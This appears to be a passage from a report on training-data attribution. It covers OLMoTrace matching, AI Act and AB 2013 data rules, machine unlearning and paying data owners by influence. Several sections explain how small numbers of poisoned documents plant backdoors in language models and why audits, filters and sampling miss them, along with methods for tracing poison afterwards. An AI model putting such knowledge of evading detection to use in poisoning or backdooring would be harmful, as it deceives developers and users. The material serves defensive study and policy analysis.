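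The participants also sorted photographs instead of judging a model's predictions, so the study tests whether examples summarize groups well, not whether they help people notice a model's mistakes. When a network misclassifies an antelope as a deer, showing the user a similar-looking deer could make the mistake more convincing.

### Matching generated text to training documents

For language models, the simplest way to find related training examples is to search for the same words that appear in the model's answer. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) does this for the OLMo models, whose training data are public. It searches 3.2 billion documents, containing 4.6 trillion tokens, in about 4.5 seconds for a typical answer. Its index lists every position in the training text in alphabetical order of the text that follows, so a search can find a phrase the way a reader finds a word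 in a dictionary.

OLMoTrace finds the longest passages of a language model's answer that appear word for word in the training data and keeps those with the least probable combinations of words. It retrieves up to ten documents for each passage, chosen at random if there are more, and ranks them with BM25 by the words they share with the prompt and answer. Another language model rated the relevance of the top document at 1.82 on average, on a scale from 0 to 3.

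The matches can help users check an answer. When a model wrote that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair, the tool found the same words in training documents. A user could open one and judge the source. In another case, the tool found a calculation from a competition problem, the number of ways to choose 4 things from 10, in data used after pretraining.

Liu and colleagues chose exact matching partly because they assumed that matching documents are likely to be influential, but they warn users not to treat a match as a cause of the answer. A model that states that 10 choose 4 is 210 could have learned the calculation from other problems. A common phrase may also appear in thousands of documents, any one of which could be removed without effect, and the user sees only ten of them, chosen at random. To show that an answer depends on a certain kind of text, researchers need a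 comparison like that of Sindlinger and colleagues, who counted only what a model trained on the full data had learned and a model trained without that text had not.

The absence of a match also does not show that a document had no influence. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) describes tests in which researchers renamed the variables in pieces of code and searched for the originals. OLMoTrace did well on pieces of 7 tokens, which rarely contained a renamed variable. On pieces longer than 15 tokens, its score for ranking the true source near the top was 30 to 45 percentage points below a competing method's. Each new name breaks a long match into short fragments that many other programs share. Paraphrasing or translating ordinary text would cause the same problem.

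A language model can also have explanations built in, as ProtoPNet does. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) trained Steerling-8B so that its score for each possible token is exactly the sum of a remainder and contributions from concepts that people can understand. Its average benchmark results were within about 10% of those of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. The sum doesn't show how much each training document contributed. For training documents, the system retrieves text similar to the output, which may not have influenced it.

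## What unequal influence means for data rules and audits

Most rules on training data apply to whole datasets, not to single samples or small groups of samples. The main example is the EU's AI Act, which sets its strictest data requirements for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or assesses creditworthiness.

### What the AI Act requires

Article 10 of the Act requires the training, validation and test data of high-risk systems to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The data must also have suitable statistical properties for the groups of people on whom the system will be used. Developers can meet these requirements with one dataset or with several taken together. They must also check the data for biases and gaps.

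Representativeness means that the training data resemble the cases the system will be used on, which roughly corresponds to the "identically distributed" half of the iid assumption. It doesn't limit the influence of any sample. Koh and Liang's hospital data could have had the right share of children and still given the model only 24 records from which to learn about them. Comparing proportions alone would not reveal this, but testing the model on each group, or looking for gaps as Article 10 requires, might.

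Article 15 requires high-risk systems to include, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for poisoning attacks on the training data. It sets no threshold for the number or share of poisoned samples. In a report on the Act's cybersecurity requirement, the Commission's Joint Research Centre (2023) concluded that safeguards outside a model can sometimes make up for weaknesses inside it, but that some systems based on emerging techniques may be unable to comply.

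As of December 2026, neither article applies yet. The EU postponed both in July with *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), they will apply from 2 December 2027 in listed areas such as recruitment and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly. Under the amended text, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, some systems also count as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements if they satisfy conditions in the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products.

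Since 2 August 2025, the EU has required providers of general-purpose models, such as large language models, to publish a summary of their training content. Providers of older models have until August 2027, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Since August 2026, the EU's AI Office has been able to enforce the rule with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

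In the form from the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), providers must name each public dataset that makes up more than 3% of their public data of one type, such as text or images. For content they scraped themselves, they must list the top 10% of internet domains by amount of content. They give the total amount of text only as a range, and the middle range runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens. They do not have to list individual works, and the AI Office will not check whether a provider used a particular one.

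In *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) had found five published summaries by 12 January 2026. They graded these on 242 measures of qualities such as clarity and completeness, and all passed except the one for Microsoft's Phi model. In March they reported in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* that OpenAI, Google and xAI had published none. Even a summary with top marks does not show which data shaped the model.

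California's AB 2013, in effect since January 2026, also requires disclosure at the dataset level. Developers of generative AI must post a "high-level summary" of their datasets. Mondaq's *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* lists the 12 kinds of information the summary must contain, including the number of data points, which developers can give as a general range.

### What a percentage can miss

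If a provider's public text datasets contain 10 trillion tokens, the 3% threshold is 300 billion tokens. The 250 documents that gave Souly and colleagues' models a backdoor contained about 420,000 tokens in total, roughly 700,000 times fewer. Their largest model was trained on far less than 10 trillion tokens, so 250 documents might not be enough to poison this provider's model. The summary is meant to inform copyright holders and others, not to find poison, so a provider could fill it in perfectly and still have a poisoned model.

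Random inspection is unlikely to find a small number of poisoned documents. If 250 of a billion documents are poisoned, an auditor who reads 100,000 at random has a 2.5% chance of seeing at least one of them. For a 95% chance, the auditor would have to read about 12 million. Software can screen the whole billion, but if it wrongly flags 0.1% of clean documents, any poisoned ones it catches will be mixed in with about a million false alarms.

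Screening also misses harm that no single document contains. In Clarke and colleagues' experiment, the poisoned number lists contained no German, and the model answered in German only after it had also trained on clean lists. A filter that checked each list separately would find nothing to reject. To find the effect, a developer would have to train a model on the mixture and test it with the right name.

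Removing samples one at a time can also miss their combined influence. *Δ-Influence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) cites an experiment in which researchers removed a random half of the poisoned images and retrained the model. The backdoor survived, although removing all the poisoned images eliminated it. Removing any single poisoned image could therefore have had almost no effect.

US agencies offer voluntary guidance on these problems. In March 2025 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) updated its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. One defence it describes is cleaning the training set before training, on the grounds that poisoned samples usually differ from ordinary ones. This works better against nonsense text than against poisoned samples that look normal.

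In May 2025 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), with the NSA, the FBI and foreign partners, published advice on securing AI data. It recommends recording where data came from and using digital signatures and cryptographic hashes. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file, so it reveals tampering after collection. But a document that was already poisoned when the developer collected it will pass the check. Records of origin are more useful in that case, because a developer who finds one poisoned document can remove everything from the same source, including documents that looked harmless.

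### Tracing a poison after the fact

Li and colleagues start from a single input on which a backdoor has worked and look for the training images responsible. Ordinary influence estimates, including EK-FAC, often missed them. Their method therefore looks at how the estimates change:

1. It computes the influence of every training image on the model's wrong answer.
2. It gives the test image a random label, blurs it, rotates it or shifts its colours, and computes the influences again.
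3. It repeats this with several such changes and flags the training images whose influence falls sharply nearly every time.

The changes break the link between the trigger and the attacker's label, so the poisoned images lose influence. In one test with 125 poisoned images out of 50,000, the influence of the poisoned images fell consistently, while that of the clean images showed no clear trend. Retraining without the flagged images removed the backdoor. Across three kinds of attack, the method did better than five other detection methods.

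The experiment used small photographs and a small network, and the method needs one example of the attack, so a developer who has never seen the trigger can't use it. But Article 15 covers responding to attacks as well as preventing them, and tracing could help with the response.

### Erasing one person's data

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, applies even to single samples. Article 17 lets people require an organization to erase their personal data in certain cases, such as when they withdraw the consent on which its use depended or when its use was unlawful, with exceptions for purposes such as freedom of expression. The article covers personal data and does not mention trained models. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board said that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous, so authorities have to decide case by case whether data protection law applies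 to it.

The AI Act's new Article 4a leaves a similar gap. It lets developers use sensitive data, such as people's ethnicity, to find and correct bias. They must delete the data once they have corrected the bias, but the article doesn't mention what the model learned from the data.

Machine unlearning tries to remove the influence of chosen samples from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) puts the cost of a single training run for a large model at up to hundreds of millions of dollars. Under the strict standard, unlearning succeeds if nobody could distinguish the resulting model from one trained without the samples. Because training is random, this standard compares two distributions of models. The inequality from differential privacy can express the comparison, with the distributions of unlearned and retrained models replacing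 those of models trained on datasets that differ in one sample.

If a sample has almost no influence, leaving the model unchanged nearly meets the standard. The standard is harder to meet for influential samples. One approach subtracts a sample's effect as estimated by the influence function, but that estimate is far too small for a sample that dominates the fit, like the one at x = 20 in the line fitted to five points.

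To reduce the computation needed for exact removal, developers can split the data into 20 parts, train a separate model on each and average the predictions. To remove a sample, they retrain only the model that used it, on a twentieth of the data. The drawback is that each model learns from much less data.

A model can meet the unlearning standard and still reproduce a fact. Sindlinger and colleagues trained a model without the supporting sentences, and it still reproduced most of the facts that the full model did, so even perfect unlearning of those sentences would leave most of the facts in place. Someone who wants a model to stop repeating their address may need more than unlearning, because other documents may contain the address too.

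### How researchers test unlearning

*Position: The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs* (2026) criticizes the most common test, which counts unlearning as successful if the model no longer gives the right answer about the deleted material. A model can pass by refusing to answer, even if the material still influences it as much as before. The test also penalizes a model that behaves just like one retrained without that material if the retrained model would still answer correctly.

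Comparing with a retrained model would be better, but *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) calls this computationally infeasible for modern language models. Most studies fine-tune an existing model on a small dataset and then try to unlearn part of it. These studies could make the comparison, since repeating only the fine-tuning is computationally feasible. But a method that works in this setting may not work on text from pretraining, where related documents are scattered through the data.

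*Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) compares the internal representations of unlearned and retrained models. Unlearning methods that looked successful when judged by model outputs often left representations that differed from a retrained model's, even for samples the model was supposed to keep. These differences may be a sign of leftover influence but don't prove it, since two models retrained with different random seeds also differ internally.

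Another test checks whether the deleted material comes back, for example after a little more training. In *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) conclude that results depend on such recovery tests, on how researchers define what to remove and on which data they keep. They add that testing the model alone is not enough if it is part of a larger system, which may still have the text in a search index or a stored memory. *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) finds that most methods sacrifice some practicality, completeness or robustness. Developers of large language models can therefore often show that they have suppressed an answer, but seldom that they have removed a sample's influence.

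### Paying data owners by influence

Ghorbani and Zou, as well as Jia and colleagues, presented the Shapley value partly as a way to compensate people for their data. In *An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI* (2024), Wang, Deng and co-authors apply it to individual outputs, such as a generated picture. They value each group of owners' works by the log-probability that a model trained on those works gives to the output, rather than by the model's accuracy. Each owner's Shapley value then determines their share of the revenue. Computing the values exactly for ten owners would require training about a thousand models.

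The choice of measure can matter more to an owner than the quality of the data. Suppose the three data owners from the Shapley example share $90. Owners 1 and 2 hold the same data from sources A and B, and owner 3 holds data from source C. Each source provides the same amount of data.

| Payment rule | Owner 1 | Owner 2 | Owner 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out score | $0 | $0 | $90 |
| Shapley value | $30 | $30 | $30 |
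| Amount of data | $36 | $36 | $18 |
| Shapley value, after owner 1 registers a second copy | $40 | $20 | $30 |

Owner 3 would argue for leave-one-out, and the other two for payment by amount of data. The last row shows how owner 1 could cheat by submitting the same dataset twice. Three identical datasets then split the $60 that two used to split, and owner 1 collects two of the three shares.

Splitting credit among copies might seem fair to a buyer, who needs only one of them, but it is less fair to an author whose work has been pirated. If a book also appears on nine pirate sites and each site counts as an owner, the author gets a tenth of the credit. Paying only the original owner avoids this, but someone must then establish who that is and how similar a text must be to count as a copy.

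Current licensing mostly avoids these questions by charging for access. According to The Straits Times' *AI giants promise publishers new way to block some scraping*, the Really Simple Licensing standard lets publishers charge bots that visit their pages. On 30 October 2026, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic promised publishers a single setting to keep their content out of AI training. The setting will cover only future training, so articles that models have already learned from will still influence those models.

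### Is attribution accurate enough?

Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* that attribution could make AI systems traceable and auditable. Their method, DABGO, takes a text that a model has generated and trains two copies of the model for ten steps each, one to make the text more likely and one to make it less likely. It then ranks training passages by how much their loss differs between the two copies. Working backwards from the output to the training data is reasonable because the influence formula gives the same value if the training and test examples are swapped.

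The tests used small models trained on Wikipedia and on literary texts. The table shows how much a single training step on the 20 highest-ranked passages changed the probability of the generated text.

| Passages chosen by | Wikipedia | Literary texts |
|---|---|---|
| DABGO | 77% | 471% |
| BM25 (shared words) | 68% | 104% |
| GECKO (text similarity) | 15% | 259% |
| TrackStar | 10% | 61% |
| Random choice | 9% | 43% |

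Berdoz and colleagues also retrained the literary model without the selected passages. The loss on the generated text rose most when they removed the passages DABGO had selected. This is direct evidence that those passages influenced the text, but they checked only a few texts.

Some results in the table also support the sceptics. TrackStar found the right sentences for facts more often than its rivals in Sindlinger and colleagues' tests. Here it barely beat random choice on Wikipedia, although Berdoz and colleagues left out one of its corrections. DABGO also ignores the direction of the effect, so payments based on it could reward someone for a passage that made the output less likely. Schoenegger and Roth note that with gradient methods, an analyst can generally choose to look for the samples with the largest effect of either sign or only for the helpful ones. The methods disagree enough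 that each side in a lawsuit could find one that suited it, and each could also choose the definition of influence that helped its case.

A contract can prevent some of this by fixing the method, the model and the treatment of copies before anyone knows the scores. The parties then need a formula that is predictable and hard to manipulate, even if it measures influence imperfectly. An imperfect measure isn't enough for a court that has to decide whether an output depended on a particular document. The court would need evidence from retraining, and usually only the developer has the data and computing power to produce it.

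Retraining is more practical for large collections than for single works. Removing one author's essay may change the loss so little that detecting the change takes hundreds of runs. If removing a publisher's whole archive shifts the loss by two standard deviations, two runs with the archive and two without it are enough for the shift to reach twice its standard error.
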